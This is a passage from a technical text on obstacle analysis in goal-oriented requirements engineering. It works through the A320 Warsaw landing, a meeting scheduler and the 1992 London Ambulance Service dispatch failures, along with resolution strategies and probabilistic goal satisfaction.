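The consistency check is only as reliable as Dom. Suppose an analyst of the A320 had recorded as a domain property that an aircraft on the runway always compresses both struts. The Warsaw landing would then have been inconsistent with Dom, and the analyst would have rejected an obstacle that later occurred. If a domain property is missing, the check can accept impossible obstacles.

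### Working backwards from the negated goal

*Regression* derives obstacles by starting from the negated goal and working backwards through domain properties. For the wheels, van Lamsweerde and Letier use three facts about what turning wheels require:

WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsOut

WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬WheelsBlocked

WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning

Aquaplaning means that the tyres ride on a film of water and lose their grip on the runway. We can derive an obstacle from the fact about WheelsOut as follows.

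1. Negate the assumption: ◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning).
2. Choose a fact about turning wheels: WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsOut.
3. Rewrite it in the equivalent form ¬WheelsOut ⇒ ¬WheelsTurning.
4. In the negated assumption, replace ¬WheelsTurning with ¬WheelsOut: ◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsOut).
5. Check that this can happen. It can, for instance when an aircraft lands on its belly.

Repeating the steps with the other two facts produces the remaining obstacles:

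◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsBlocked)

◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning)

Each result obstructs the assumption. If the aircraft is moving on the runway at some position with its wheels not out, the wheels are not turning at that position, so MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning is false. The same argument works for blocked wheels and aquaplaning.

The aquaplaning fact is an idealization, however. In Warsaw, the plane probably began aquaplaning at the start of the rollout, yet its wheels still reached the speed at which the brakes start to work. A more precise obstacle would require aquaplaning severe enough to stop the wheels.

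In general, the analyst looks for a domain property A ⇒ B in which B matches part of the current formula, replaces that part with A, and repeats the step as often as necessary. The part must not lie under an odd number of negations. For example, wheels that turn faster than 72 knots are certainly turning. If an analyst used this fact to replace WheelsTurning *inside* ¬WheelsTurning, the result would be

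◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsFasterThan72Knots)

An aircraft that taxis slowly on turning wheels satisfies this formula without violating the assumption, so the formula is not an obstacle. In the correct derivation, the analyst replaces ¬WheelsTurning as a whole.

For most goals the useful domain properties have the form T ⇒ P, where T is the goal's target condition and P is something T requires. One step of regression then gives these results:

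| Goal | Negated goal | Candidate obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain: C ⇒ T | ◊(C ∧ ¬T) | ◊(C ∧ ¬P) |
| Maintain: C ⇒ T W N | ◊(C ∧ (¬N U (¬N ∧ ¬T))) | ◊(C ∧ (¬N U (¬N ∧ ¬P))) |
| Achieve: C ⇒ ◊T | ◊(C ∧ □¬T) | ◊(C ∧ □¬P) |
| Achieve with a deadline: C ⇒ ◊≤d T | ◊(C ∧ □≤d ¬T) | ◊(C ∧ □≤d ¬P) |

A Maintain goal fails if P is false for a single moment while the goal applies. Obstructing an Achieve goal in this way requires P to stay false forever, or until the deadline if there is one. Each candidate obstacle still has to pass the consistency check.

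The analyst does not need a complete Dom at the start. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde suggests asking what conditions are necessary for the target, which can reveal domain properties that nobody had written down.

The A320's real assumption shows how this might work. A main shock absorber compresses only under a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, so

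BothStrutsCompressed ⇒ LeftLoad ≥ 6300 ∧ RightLoad ≥ 6300

and regression gives

◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ (LeftLoad < 6300 ∨ RightLoad < 6300))

Although the aircraft weighed nearly 59 tonnes, the load on one main leg could stay below 6.3 tonnes after touchdown, because at high speed the wings still carry much of the weight and in a banked landing one leg touches down first. If an analyst had asked pilots whether an aircraft could roll along a runway with less than 6.3 tonnes on one leg, they might well have described a landing like the one in Warsaw, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

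Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend deriving obstacles from leaf goals, because obstacles to high-level goals are vague and need a lot of refinement. But an obstacle to a subgoal does not necessarily obstruct its parent, since the subgoals are sufficient for the parent but may not be necessary. For example, near the end of the runway in Warsaw, the wheels had locked and were sliding on water and steam, while both reversers stayed on until the impact. The subgoal MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning was therefore false, but its parent goal was true.

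The three wheel obstacles do obstruct the parent if reverse thrust is available *only* when the wheels turn:

ReverseThrustEnabled ⇒ WheelsTurning

This condition seems to be implicit in Jackson's example, but neither subgoal requires it. An analyst who wants to know how serious an obstacle is for the parent goal has to state it explicitly.

### When a list of obstacles is complete

A set of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is *domain-complete* for a goal G if

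¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

In other words, if none of the obstacles occurs, the goal is guaranteed. Van Lamsweerde and Letier consider this especially desirable for high-priority goals such as safety goals.

The three wheel obstacles are not domain-complete on the facts used so far. Consider an aircraft that moves on the runway with its wheels out, not blocked and not aquaplaning, but also not turning. None of the three obstacles occurs, no domain property rules this situation out, and the assumption still fails. The set becomes complete only if Dom also contains

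MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning ⇒ WheelsTurning

The proof uses this property. At any position where the aircraft is moving on the runway and none of the three obstacles occurs, the wheels are out, not blocked and not aquaplaning, so they are turning.

The added property is much stronger than the facts used to derive the obstacles. Each of those facts gives one condition necessary for the wheels to turn, while the added property is true only if nothing else can stop them. The Warsaw landing casts doubt on it. If WheelsTurning refers to the wheels on both main legs, the property doesn't account for wheels that are still in the air or barely touching the runway.

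Van Lamsweerde and Letier give a procedure for completing a set. The analyst writes down the remaining case, in which the goal fails although none of the known obstacles is present:

◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning)

If the remaining case contradicts Dom, the set was already complete. Otherwise, adding that case makes the set complete, but only as a catch-all. The analyst then has to regress or refine it until it describes something specific, such as a main leg that has not touched down.

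Formal completeness is therefore easy to achieve and is a poor measure of how useful a list of obstacles is. The negated goal alone is a domain-complete set, since the goal holds whenever its negation does not. The criterion is useful because it forces the analyst either to look for more causes or to state, as a domain property that experts can challenge, that no others exist.

### Obstacle trees

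Obstacles, like goals, can have AND-refinements and OR-refinements. An AND-refinement of an obstacle must meet the same three conditions as an AND-refinement of a goal. In an OR-refinement, each smaller obstacle is consistent with Dom and is enough to cause the larger one. The three wheel obstacles form an OR-refinement of "the aircraft is moving and its wheels are not turning". If an obstacle to G has an OR-refinement, each smaller obstacle in it is also an obstacle to G.

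Van Lamsweerde points out that ordinary logical equivalences can drive some refinements. For example, ¬(A ∨ B) is equivalent to ¬A ∧ ¬B, which suggests an AND-refinement, and ¬(A ∧ B) is equivalent to ¬A ∨ ¬B, which suggests an OR-refinement. Applied to the A320's spoilers, which needed either compressed struts or fast wheels, these equivalences give the upper part of the following tree:

- The spoilers stay locked while the aircraft moves on the runway. This requires both of the following at the same moment:
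  - At least one main strut is not compressed, for either of these reasons:
    - The left strut is not compressed
    - The right strut is not compressed
  - The wheels on at least one main leg are not turning faster than 72 knots, for reasons such as these:
    - They have not touched down
    - They are blocked
    - They are aquaplaning

Aquaplaning can keep the spoilers locked only while a strut is also uncompressed. The reversers have a simpler obstacle tree because an uncompressed strut is enough to lock them.

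An obstacle tree resembles the *fault tree* used in safety engineering, which starts with an unwanted event and breaks it down into combinations of causes. Engineers usually build fault trees informally, with help from domain experts. An obstacle tree starts from the negation of a goal, so the failure being analyzed is clear, and engineers can check each branch against Dom. They can also test whether an OR-refinement is complete, meaning that the larger obstacle cannot occur if none of the smaller ones does.

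Van Lamsweerde and Letier made it optional for the alternatives in an OR-refinement to be *disjoint*, meaning that no two can occur together, but van Lamsweerde's later account lists disjointness among the conditions for correctness. The wheel obstacles are not disjoint, since the wheels in Warsaw were both blocked and aquaplaning at the end. Overlapping causes are not a problem when the aim is to find what can go wrong, but they make it harder to add up probabilities.

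### Using prompts instead of formulas

Formal derivation takes time, even when ready-made obstruction patterns shorten it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore also offer informal heuristics. One applies whenever an agent must monitor or control something to achieve its goal, and prompts the analyst to ask what could be wrong with the agent's information:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | An invitation to a meeting never reaches a participant |
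| Late | The participant receives it after the meeting |
| Wrong | The invitation gives the wrong date |
| Out of date | The control tower in Warsaw had delayed wind data |
| Wrongly interpreted | The crew in Warsaw believed that both main legs were on the ground |
| Confused | The participant mixes up two meetings, or an agent mixes up two units of measurement |

Similar prompts cover resources, which may be unavailable, late, broken or the wrong ones. If an Achieve goal depends on a condition staying true until the target is reached, the analyst should also ask what happens if it stops being true too early. Van Lamsweerde and Letier compare the heuristics to the guidewords of HAZOP, a method in which engineers look for hazards using words such as "more", "less" and "late".

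The heuristics are easier to use than regression but less accurate, and they don't guarantee that a candidate is an obstacle or that the list is complete. One of their prompts leads the analyst to the crew's false belief in Warsaw, for example, but the analyst still has to work out which goal the belief obstructs and how. The belief matters for the goal that the crew abandon an unsafe landing and go around for another attempt. It did not keep the reversers locked, since they would have stayed locked even if the crew had known that the left leg was still off the ground.

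However, regression can only use facts that are already in Dom or that somebody thinks to add. A prompt about wrong beliefs can help an analyst find a missing fact and then use it in a formal derivation.

### The meeting scheduler

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also tried their techniques on a meeting scheduler, a standard example in requirements research and the subject of Potts's informal analysis. The goal is that a person whom the organizer wants at a meeting eventually takes part:

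Intended ⇒ ◊Participates

They refine it with a version of the guard pattern from the railway example, where the guard is that the person knows about the meeting and finds its date and place convenient. Each subgoal has its own obstacles:

| Subgoal | Some obstacles |
|---|---|
| Intended ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ⇒ ◊Participates | The organizer postpones the meeting indefinitely; something comes up at the last minute; the participant believes the wrong date |
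| Intended ⇒ ◊(Informed ∧ Convenient) | The participant never hears of the meeting; the meeting is never convenient |
| Intended ⇒ □Intended | The organizer no longer wants the participant there |

The obstacles about postponement and last-minute problems come from a single domain property, that nobody can take part in a meeting unless it is held and is convenient for them:

Participates ⇒ Holds ∧ Convenient

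Negating the subgoal and regressing it through this property gives

◊(Intended ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ∧ □(¬Holds ∨ ¬Convenient))

The meeting suits the participant at first, but then it either never takes place or takes place only when it no longer suits her. The analyst can go further by asking what "convenient" requires. If both the date and the location must suit the participant, the last-minute problem splits into one about the date and one about the location. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest stopping when an obstacle is precise enough for the analyst to describe a scenario and choose a way to resolve the obstacle.

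The obstacles in the middle row are not domain-complete. Suppose the meeting suits a participant until Tuesday, and the invitation reaches her on Wednesday. She hears of the meeting, and it was convenient for a while, so neither obstacle in that row occurs. But she is never informed while it is convenient, so the subgoal fails. One of the general refinement patterns in the same paper includes this case, although the example omits it.

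Potts had informally found 17 obstacles to the scheduler's goals. Van Lamsweerde and Letier report that their formal techniques generated all 17 and about a dozen more. This is encouraging, but the test was not independent, because they had developed the techniques, already knew Potts's list, and could choose domain properties that led to the obstacles on it. This concern applies less to the extra obstacles, which were not on the list, but their number doesn't show whether any would have mattered to a real user. Van Lamsweerde and Letier leave it to the engineer to decide which of the many possible obstacles deserve attention.

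## Obstacle analysis of the London Ambulance Service failures

Obstacle analysis means finding obstacles and deciding what to do about them. Van Lamsweerde and Letier demonstrate both steps on London's ambulance dispatch system, which involves many more agents than a runway landing and whose collapse is well documented.

### What went wrong in 1992

The London Ambulance Service covered about 600 square miles and took 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how staff traditionally handled them. A control assistant wrote each call on a paper form, a conveyor belt carried the form to colleagues who chose an ambulance, and a dispatcher telephoned its station or had a radio operator call the crew. New dispatch software was meant to do most of this. A location system tracked the vehicles,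 crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a data terminal in the ambulance, and the software proposed the nearest free vehicle. If that vehicle was within 11 minutes of the incident, the call taker could send it without consulting anyone.

The service switched to the full system at 7 a.m. on 26 October. At the same time it rearranged the control room, stopped using paper records and began dispatching across all of London instead of in three divisions. The software needed nearly perfect information about each vehicle's location and availability, but did not get it. Messages disappeared in radio blackspots and on crowded channels. Some crews pressed the status buttons in the wrong order or not at all, and some took a different vehicle from the one the software had chosen.

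Because its records were wrong, the software sent several ambulances to one incident or passed over the closest ambulance. Inconsistencies produced exception messages that staff had to sort out by hand, and unanswered messages produced more messages. The growing lists slowed the software and scrolled off the top of the screens. People who were still waiting phoned again, and the average ringing time peaked at around 10 minutes. Yet the service carried fewer emergency patients on both 26 and 27 October than on an average day that month. The inquiry team concluded that the computer system's design was at fault and that the system had not failed in a technical sense on those two days, since it had mostly done what it was designed to do.

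The failure of 4 November had a different cause. By then the service had gone back to printing out incidents and having staff choose the ambulance. Shortly after 2 a.m. the software slowed down and then locked up because the server had run out of memory. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used up a little memory with every mobilization. The backup server did not take over because the supplier had never set it up to work with the printers. Staff returned to pen and paper. The inquiry team noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. In February 1993 the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told the Commons that the report had found failures "on all sides" (Hansard, 1993).

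### From the inquiry report to a goal graph

Van Lamsweerde and Letier published their analysis in October 2000, eight years later. They reconstructed the service's goals from the inquiry report, starting from the common-sense goal that incidents get resolved and adding goals that the report stated or implied. Refinement patterns helped them find goals that were still missing. The upper part of the graph looks like this:

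- IncidentResolved
  - IncidentReported
  - AmbulanceIntervention
    - AmbulanceMobilization
      - IncidentFiled
      - AmbulanceAllocated
      - AllocatedAmbulanceMobilized
    - MobilizedAmbulanceIntervention
  - IncidentResolvedByIntervention

The analysis includes nine agents. Four are people: the control assistant who takes the call, the resource allocator who chooses ambulances, the radio operator and the ambulance crew. The other five are the dispatch software, the vehicle location system, the communication infrastructure, the station printer and the data terminal. Leaf goals assigned to the dispatch software are requirements, while those assigned to the other eight agents are assumptions.

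The time limits come from ORCON, the national standard for ambulance response, which allowed 3 minutes to mobilize an ambulance and 14 minutes from the call to its arrival. For a single incident, and with the choice among ambulances left implicit, van Lamsweerde and Letier's formula for the first limit comes to

CallAnswered ⇒ ◊≤3m (Mobilized ∧ ●(Available ∧ Near))

Near means that the ambulance is at most 11 minutes' travel from the incident. The formula requires that, within 3 minutes of the call, some ambulance is mobilized that was free and near one step earlier. The "one step earlier" is there because an ambulance stops being free once it is mobilized. The other limit is the remaining 11 minutes:

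Mobilized ∧ Near ⇒ ◊≤11m Intervention

Under the milestone pattern, the two limits add up to ORCON's 14 minutes, but the goals leave a small gap. The mobilization goal guarantees the distance only for the step before the ambulance is mobilized. An ambulance driving away from the incident could be 11 minutes away at that step and slightly further at the next, so the arrival goal would not apply to it. Moving Near outside the inner brackets closes the gap.

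### Deriving the ways to arrive late

The negation of the arrival goal is the obstacle that the ambulance does not arrive in time:

◊(Mobilized ∧ Near ∧ □≤11m ¬Intervention)

This is too general to act on. The analyst could now use regression, but van Lamsweerde and Letier also provide *obstruction patterns*, which are derivations they have already checked with the theorem prover STeP. Each pattern pairs a kind of domain property to look for with the obstacle that follows from it. Here are four of the patterns for a goal C ⇒ ◊T, with examples added for illustration:

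| Pattern | Domain property | Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | C ∧ ◊T ⇒ ¬T W M | ◊(C ∧ □¬M) | A crew needs an order before it can leave, and no order ever comes |
| Blocking | B ⇒ □¬T | ◊(C ∧ (¬T U B)) | A crash wrecks the ambulance on its way |
| Starvation | T ⇒ P | ◊(C ∧ □(¬T U ¬P)) | Whenever the only nearby ambulance is free, it goes to some other caller |
| Non-persistence | C ∧ ◊T ⇒ P W (P ∧ T) | ◊(C ∧ (¬T U ¬P)) | Something that must last until the arrival ends too early |

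Non-persistence suits a journey. To apply it, the analyst looks for a condition P that has to stay true from the moment of mobilization up to and including the arrival. With the deadline added, the domain property to look for is

Mobilized ∧ Near ∧ ◊≤11m Intervention ⇒ P W (P ∧ Intervention)

Van Lamsweerde and Letier take two candidates for P from the goal's own condition. One is Mobilized itself. The other, here called Closer, is that the travel time to the incident is shorter than it was one step before. Substituting each into the pattern gives two obstacles:

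◊(Mobilized ∧ Near ∧ (¬Intervention U≤11m ¬Mobilized))

◊(Mobilized ∧ Near ∧ (¬Intervention U≤11m ¬Closer))

The sign U≤11m is an "until" whose second condition comes true within 11 minutes. They name the first obstacle AmbulanceMobilizationRetracted and the second MobilizedAmbulanceStoppedOrInWrongDirection.

To prove that the first one obstructs the goal, suppose a nearby ambulance is mobilized at position i, and at a later position j, within 11 minutes, it is no longer mobilized and has not arrived before j. If it did arrive within the 11 minutes, the domain property would require it to stay mobilized until then, so it would have to arrive before j. This contradicts the assumption, so the ambulance misses the deadline.

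The next level of causes comes partly from what "mobilized" means. In this model an ambulance is mobilized for an incident if and only if it has a crew and its destination is the place of the incident, so a changed destination ends the mobilization. With further regression, patterns and heuristics, van Lamsweerde and Letier arrive at this tree:

- The mobilized ambulance is not at its destination in time
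  - Its mobilization is retracted
    - Its destination changes, for instance because the crew confuses two locations
    - The crew forgets the destination
    - Somebody cancels the mobilization
  - It stops or goes in the wrong direction
    - It stops
      - It breaks down or has an accident
      - It is stuck in traffic
    - It goes in the wrong direction
      - The crew is lost, for instance in unfamiliar territory
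      - Traffic is diverted

The tree is sensible, but the formula behind its second branch is not quite right. Van Lamsweerde and Letier present "the ambulance keeps getting closer" as a domain property, but it is false. An ambulance parked at its station is not getting closer at the step when the order arrives, so the obstacle formula is true of every ambulance sent from a station, including those that arrive on time. An ambulance five minutes away can also wait a minute at a junction and still arrive in six. Conversely, an ambulance eight minutes away in heavy traffic may get closer at every step, but half as fast as it should, and arrive after 16 minutes without stopping or taking a wrong turn.

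A more exact obstacle is that, at some point t minutes after mobilization, the ambulance has not arrived and is still more than the remaining 11 − t minutes away. This covers the slow ambulance but excludes the harmless stop. The property about staying mobilized has a similar but smaller flaw, since a dispatcher could cancel an ambulance by mistake, restore the order a minute later and still have it arrive in time. The pattern still served its main purpose of prompting analysts to ask what must hold throughout the journey.

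### Comparing the obstacles with the events

Van Lamsweerde and Letier then compared their obstacles with what had happened in October and November 1992. Their published comparison covers two parts of the graph: getting the order to the allocated ambulance, and letting the control room know that the ambulance has left. Without subobstacles, it has 35 entries, and 8 of them have a matching event. One obstacle appears twice, because it obstructs two goals, so the matches come down to these seven:

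| Responsible agent | Obstacle | Event in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch software | It does not send the order to the station | No telephone line was free |
| Communication infrastructure | The order does not reach the station | Radio congestion and blackspots |
| Ambulance crew | Another ambulance takes the order | Crews took different vehicles from those allocated |
| Ambulance crew | The crew forgets to acknowledge the order | Crews did not press the status buttons |
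| Ambulance crew | The crew presses the wrong button | Crews pressed buttons in the wrong order |
| Communication infrastructure | The acknowledgement does not reach the control room | A bottleneck in communications, and blackspots |
| Dispatch software | It ignores an acknowledgement it has received | The software failed to catch all the data |

The other entries are possible failures, such as an unreadable printout, an order that goes to the wrong station, or an acknowledgement recorded for the wrong ambulance.

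Van Lamsweerde and Letier write that their obstacles cover the various problems that occurred. The obstacles do cover the individual faults in the table, but not the feedback loop that turned those faults into a collapse. On 26 October, wrong records produced exception messages, which slowed down the software. The delays led to repeat calls, which tied up the staff who might have corrected the records. Van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that combinations of obstacles made both failures worse, and they recommend resolutions that deal with combinations, but their trees don't represent such a loop. The crash of 4 November fits the list only loosely, because its nearest match, "the software does not send the order", would cover almost any breakdown of the software.

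A more basic problem is that the goal graph and the failures came from the same document. The inquiry team wrote about the status buttons because crews had misused them, and about the choice of vehicle because crews had ignored it. A graph built from that account will naturally have goals about acknowledging orders and keeping unallocated ambulances at their stations, and negating those goals reproduces the failures. The comparison shows that the method can express what happened, but it is not evidence that an analyst in 1991 would have predicted it. The techniques were not fixed beforehand either. *Integrating Obstacles in Goal-Driven Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 1998) presented the initial ideas, and the later paper added the ambulance case together with many more patterns and heuristics. A fairer test would be to give analysts only the 1991 specification and then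 compare the obstacles they identify with the failures.

An analyst looking for obstacles would have had evidence to work with. Stations had long chosen which vehicle to send, and managers knew this, since they expected the new software to end the practice. During partial trials in the months before October 1992, staff also ran into radio blackspots, overloaded channels at shift changes and crews in unexpected vehicles. But the ambulance crews, who knew most about these obstacles, had little part in setting the goals or writing the specification.

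It is also doubtful that a list of obstacles would have stopped the launch. According to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority, the service went live with 81 known problems unsolved. The service had classified two of them as severe, one of which was that the software misread the status sent by the data terminals. Van Lamsweerde and Letier write only that handling the obstacles would have forced engineers to raise the issues, and that resolving these would "hopefully" have ruled out the failures.

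### What to do about an order taken by the wrong ambulance

The obstacle that appears twice in the comparison, a crew taking a different ambulance from the one allocated, is a useful case for testing resolutions. Suppose a station has two ambulances, A and B. The software allocates A and prints an order at the station, but the crew takes B. The patient may not notice, since B leaves from the same place. But the software's records now show A on the road and B at the station. At the next call nearby, the software allocates B, which has gone, while A stands idle. The obstacle defeats two goals: that the allocated ambulance leaves, and that the software knows accurately which ambulances are free. The second failure does more damage because it affects other patients.

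Van Lamsweerde and Letier divide resolutions into those that eliminate an obstacle, those that make it rarer and those that tolerate it. The examples here are theirs, except those for weakening the goal, strong mitigation and doing nothing, which are illustrations.

| Strategy | What the analyst does | For the order taken by the wrong ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | Refines a higher goal in another way, so that the obstructed goal disappears | The order goes to the station without naming an ambulance |
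| Agent substitution | Assigns a goal to another agent | Crews choose the vehicle instead of the software |
| Prevention | Adds a goal that the obstacle never occurs | No ambulance leaves without an order of its own |
| Weakening the goal | Changes the goal so that it tolerates the obstacle | Any free ambulance at the station may leave |
| Domain transformation | Changes the world so that the obstacle is impossible or harmless | The printed order no longer shows the location, which appears only on the terminal in the allocated ambulance |
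| Reduction | Makes the obstacle less frequent | Crews get rewards or penalties |
| Weak mitigation | Guarantees a weaker version of the goal when the obstacle occurs | The allocated ambulance leaves, or the control room learns which one left instead |
| Strong mitigation | Guarantees a parent goal by other means when the obstacle occurs | If the vehicle taken was not fit for the job, the control room sends another within the 3 minutes |
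| Doing nothing | Accepts the obstacle | The control room lives with some wrong records |

Another strategy on the list, *restoration*, adds a goal requiring the obstructed goal to hold again soon after the obstacle occurs. It makes little sense here, because calling B back so that A can go would only delay help for the patient. It works better when a crew overlooks an order on its data terminal. The terminal could sound a signal, or the software could detect that nobody has responded and allocate another ambulance.

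Mitigation limits the consequences when the obstructed goal still fails. Strong mitigation achieves the parent goal in full. In the mine, an alarm gets the miners out when the water flow is excessive, so no miner drowns even though the mine floods. Weak mitigation achieves less. A meeting participant with a last-minute problem sends apologies, so the organizer knows why she is absent, but she still misses the meeting. In Van Lamsweerde and Letier's mitigation of the wrong-ambulance obstacle, the crew tells the radio operator about the swap and the operator updates the records. They do not label it strong or weak, but it is closest to the weak form.

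Preventing ambulances from leaving without their own orders also makes it less likely that two will turn up at one incident. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest that somebody at the station could enforce this rule, or a device could keep an ambulance from departing until its terminal shows an order.

Between the two failures, the service in effect tried goal substitution. From the afternoon of 27 October, control staff contacted the station nearest to an incident, and stations again had some freedom to choose the vehicle. Voice radio was available to clear up misunderstandings, a form of mitigation. The inquiry team reports that this worked reasonably well until the crash of 4 November, and that crews were more comfortable with it. The trial lasted only about a week, and the service had also put more people on the telephones, which may have contributed to the improvement.

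### Carrying a weaker goal through the graph

Weakening a goal looks like the cheapest strategy, since only a formula changes. But other goals depend on that formula. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with an ambulance that breaks down, and leave out the deadlines. Before the change, the refinement follows the milestone pattern:

Reported ⇒ ◊Mobilized

Mobilized ⇒ ◊Intervention

Together these guarantee that every reported incident gets an ambulance. A breakdown on the way obstructs the second subgoal, so the analyst limits it to ambulances that do not break down before they arrive:

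Mobilized ∧ (¬Breakdown W Intervention) ⇒ ◊Intervention

The crew can now meet its goal, but meeting both subgoals no longer guarantees the parent goal. Suppose somebody reports an incident, the control room mobilizes an ambulance, and the ambulance breaks down permanently. The first subgoal is met because an ambulance was mobilized, and the weakened subgoal is met because it requires nothing of a broken-down ambulance, but nobody reaches the patient.

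To restore the guarantee, the analyst has to put the new condition into the other subgoal too:

Reported ⇒ ◊(Mobilized ∧ (¬Breakdown W Intervention))

Every reported incident must now eventually get an ambulance that will not break down on the way. Because the crew's duty was weakened, the control room has a stronger one and may have to send a second or third ambulance. The new goal is unrealizable as it stands because it refers to the future, and nobody can know at dispatch which ambulance will break down. The analyst has to refine it again, for instance into detecting a breakdown and sending a replacement.

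Adding the deadlines back makes this harder. If mobilization takes the full 3 minutes and the ambulance breaks down 6 minutes later, 9 of the 14 minutes have gone. Even if the control room learns of the breakdown at once, mobilizing a replacement may take another 3 minutes, which leaves 2 for the journey. The service would have to keep spare ambulances very close to every incident, or accept that the 14-minute goal does not hold after a breakdown. Accepting that would move the exception up another level in the graph, where it concerns the public as well as the crew.

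### Resolutions with obstacles of their own

Each new goal can have its own obstacles, and several of these were already known in London. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call it quite risky to show the location only on the terminal if terminals are likely to break down. The 1992 trials had found that terminals sometimes locked up, which under this proposal would leave a crew with an order but no address. The device that holds back an ambulance without an order is worse, because a lock-up could keep a needed ambulance in the station if the device depends on the same terminal.

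The mitigation keeps the records correct only if the crew reports the swap by radio and the operator enters it. On 26 October, the service had told staff to minimise voice communication to reduce the load on the radio channels. More data messages got through that day, according to the inquiry team, but without voice contact nobody corrected the wrong and duplicate allocations. An analyst who chose this mitigation would therefore need to add the goal that a radio channel is free when a crew has a swap to report, which conflicts with the goal of keeping voice traffic low.

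Crews getting lost in unfamiliar territory is another example. Under the manual system, the service divided London into areas and sent ambulances to incidents in their own area. The system that failed abandoned this policy, so crews often worked further and further from their home stations. Van Lamsweerde and Letier report that the redesigned system restored the divisions, a change they classify as both obstacle reduction and goal substitution. But when the nearest free ambulance is just across a boundary, the policy makes the patient wait longer. The goal graph doesn't include frequencies, so it can't be used to determine whether this happens more often than crews getting lost.

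A resolution can also interfere with other goals in the graph, so van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend repeating conflict analysis after adding one. They also advise against choosing a resolution too early, because an obstacle that looks minor may later prove to obstruct more goals. When two resolutions cost about the same, they prefer the one that addresses more obstacles. For example, a single goal of avoiding inaccurate availability information may address both a terminal that shows the wrong status and one that fails to send the status.

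### When to stop refining

An analyst can always add another level to an obstacle tree. Crews get lost because they don't know the area, which may be because of how the service allocates them. Van Lamsweerde and Letier would stop refining only when they can choose a resolution and the remaining risk is acceptable compared with the cost of reducing it. An analyst can also stop looking for alternatives at a given level once the set of subobstacles is domain-complete. Dividing the system into smaller agents gives more detailed obstacles but takes more work.

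They use the vehicle location system as an example of stopping the analysis early. They negated the goal to obtain the obstacle, that the reported location is wrong, and refined it no further. They did not know enough about the equipment to continue, and they argue that it wasn't necessary, since the dispatch software has to cope with wrong locations whatever their cause. The inquiry team similarly thought the software should have been able to deal with occasional location errors.

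However, the inquiry team also listed causes, including poor installation, radio blackspots and an error in a formula, uncorrected until October 1992, that made the system fail to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. The cause matters little to an engineer designing the dispatch software to tolerate wrong locations, but an engineer who wants to eliminate them needs to know it, because a faulty formula is easy to correct and a blackspot may need a new transmitter. How far to refine an obstacle therefore depends partly on which resolutions are still open, and stopping at "the location is wrong" mostly limits the analyst to tolerating the error.

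## Estimating how likely obstacles are and generating them by machine

Under the definition used so far, a system satisfies a goal only if every history it could produce satisfies that goal. No ambulance service can meet a response-time limit in this sense, because a single ambulance stuck behind a lorry is enough to violate it. The ORCON standard was less strict, requiring its 14-minute limit to be met in at least 95% of cases. To check a goal like that, an analyst has to know how often each obstacle occurs, which cannot be worked out by logic alone.

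### Measuring how well a system meets a goal

Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, criticize the usual way of scoring designs, in which analysts rate each design from 0 to 1 on goals such as "fast call taking" and "accurate allocation" and then take a weighted average. They argue that nobody can explain what a score of 0.7 for "fast intervention" means, and that nobody can check the weights, even once the system is running.

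They replace the scores with quantities that somebody could measure in the ambulance service. A *quality variable* is a random variable attached to a goal, such as the time from the first report of an incident to the arrival of the first ambulance. An *objective function* turns the variable into something to maximize or minimize, here the probability that the response takes at most 14 minutes. *Refinement equations* connect the variables of a parent goal to those of its subgoals:

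ResponseTime = MobilizationTime + Distance + Delay

Distance is the expected travel time, and Delay is the difference between the actual and the expected time.

This avoids the mistake of multiplying the success rates of subgoals that have deadlines to get the success rate of the parent goal. In a hypothetical ambulance service, mobilization takes 2 or 4 minutes and the journey takes 9 or 12, with all four combinations equally likely. The 3-minute limit for mobilization and the 11-minute limit for the journey are each met half the time, so both are met in a quarter of cases. But the total time is 11, 13, 14 or 16 minutes, so the ambulance arrives within 14 minutes in three quarters of cases. Multiplying gives too low a figure because it ignores that a quick journey can make up for a slow start.

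Letier and van Lamsweerde used such equations to compare three designs for London. The inputs are, in their words, "plausible (but fictitious)".

| | Paper-based | Software allocates, radio operators send orders | Software allocates and sends orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to take a call | 60 s | 50 s | 50 s |
| Mean time to allocate an ambulance | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Mean time to mobilize it | 80 s | 80 s | 50 s |
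| Mean time to notice a failed mobilization | 2 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| Responses within 8 minutes | 30% | 47% | 52% |
| Responses within 14 minutes | 84% | 93% | 95% |

Only the fully automated design reaches both government targets (50% within 8 minutes and 95% within 14). This assumes that its records are as accurate as the old paper ones. Letier and van Lamsweerde then raised three error rates: free ambulances recorded as busy went from 2% to 10%, busy ones recorded as free from 1% to 5%, and failed mobilizations from 1% to 10%. The results fell to 45% and 90%, below those of the half-automated design with its original error rates. The ranking of the designs therefore depends on the quality of the records, and that quality broke down in October 1992.

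An analyst can also solve the equations in reverse to find the highest error rates at which the design still meets its targets. Those rates then become requirements on the accuracy of the records.

### From leaf obstacles to the top goal

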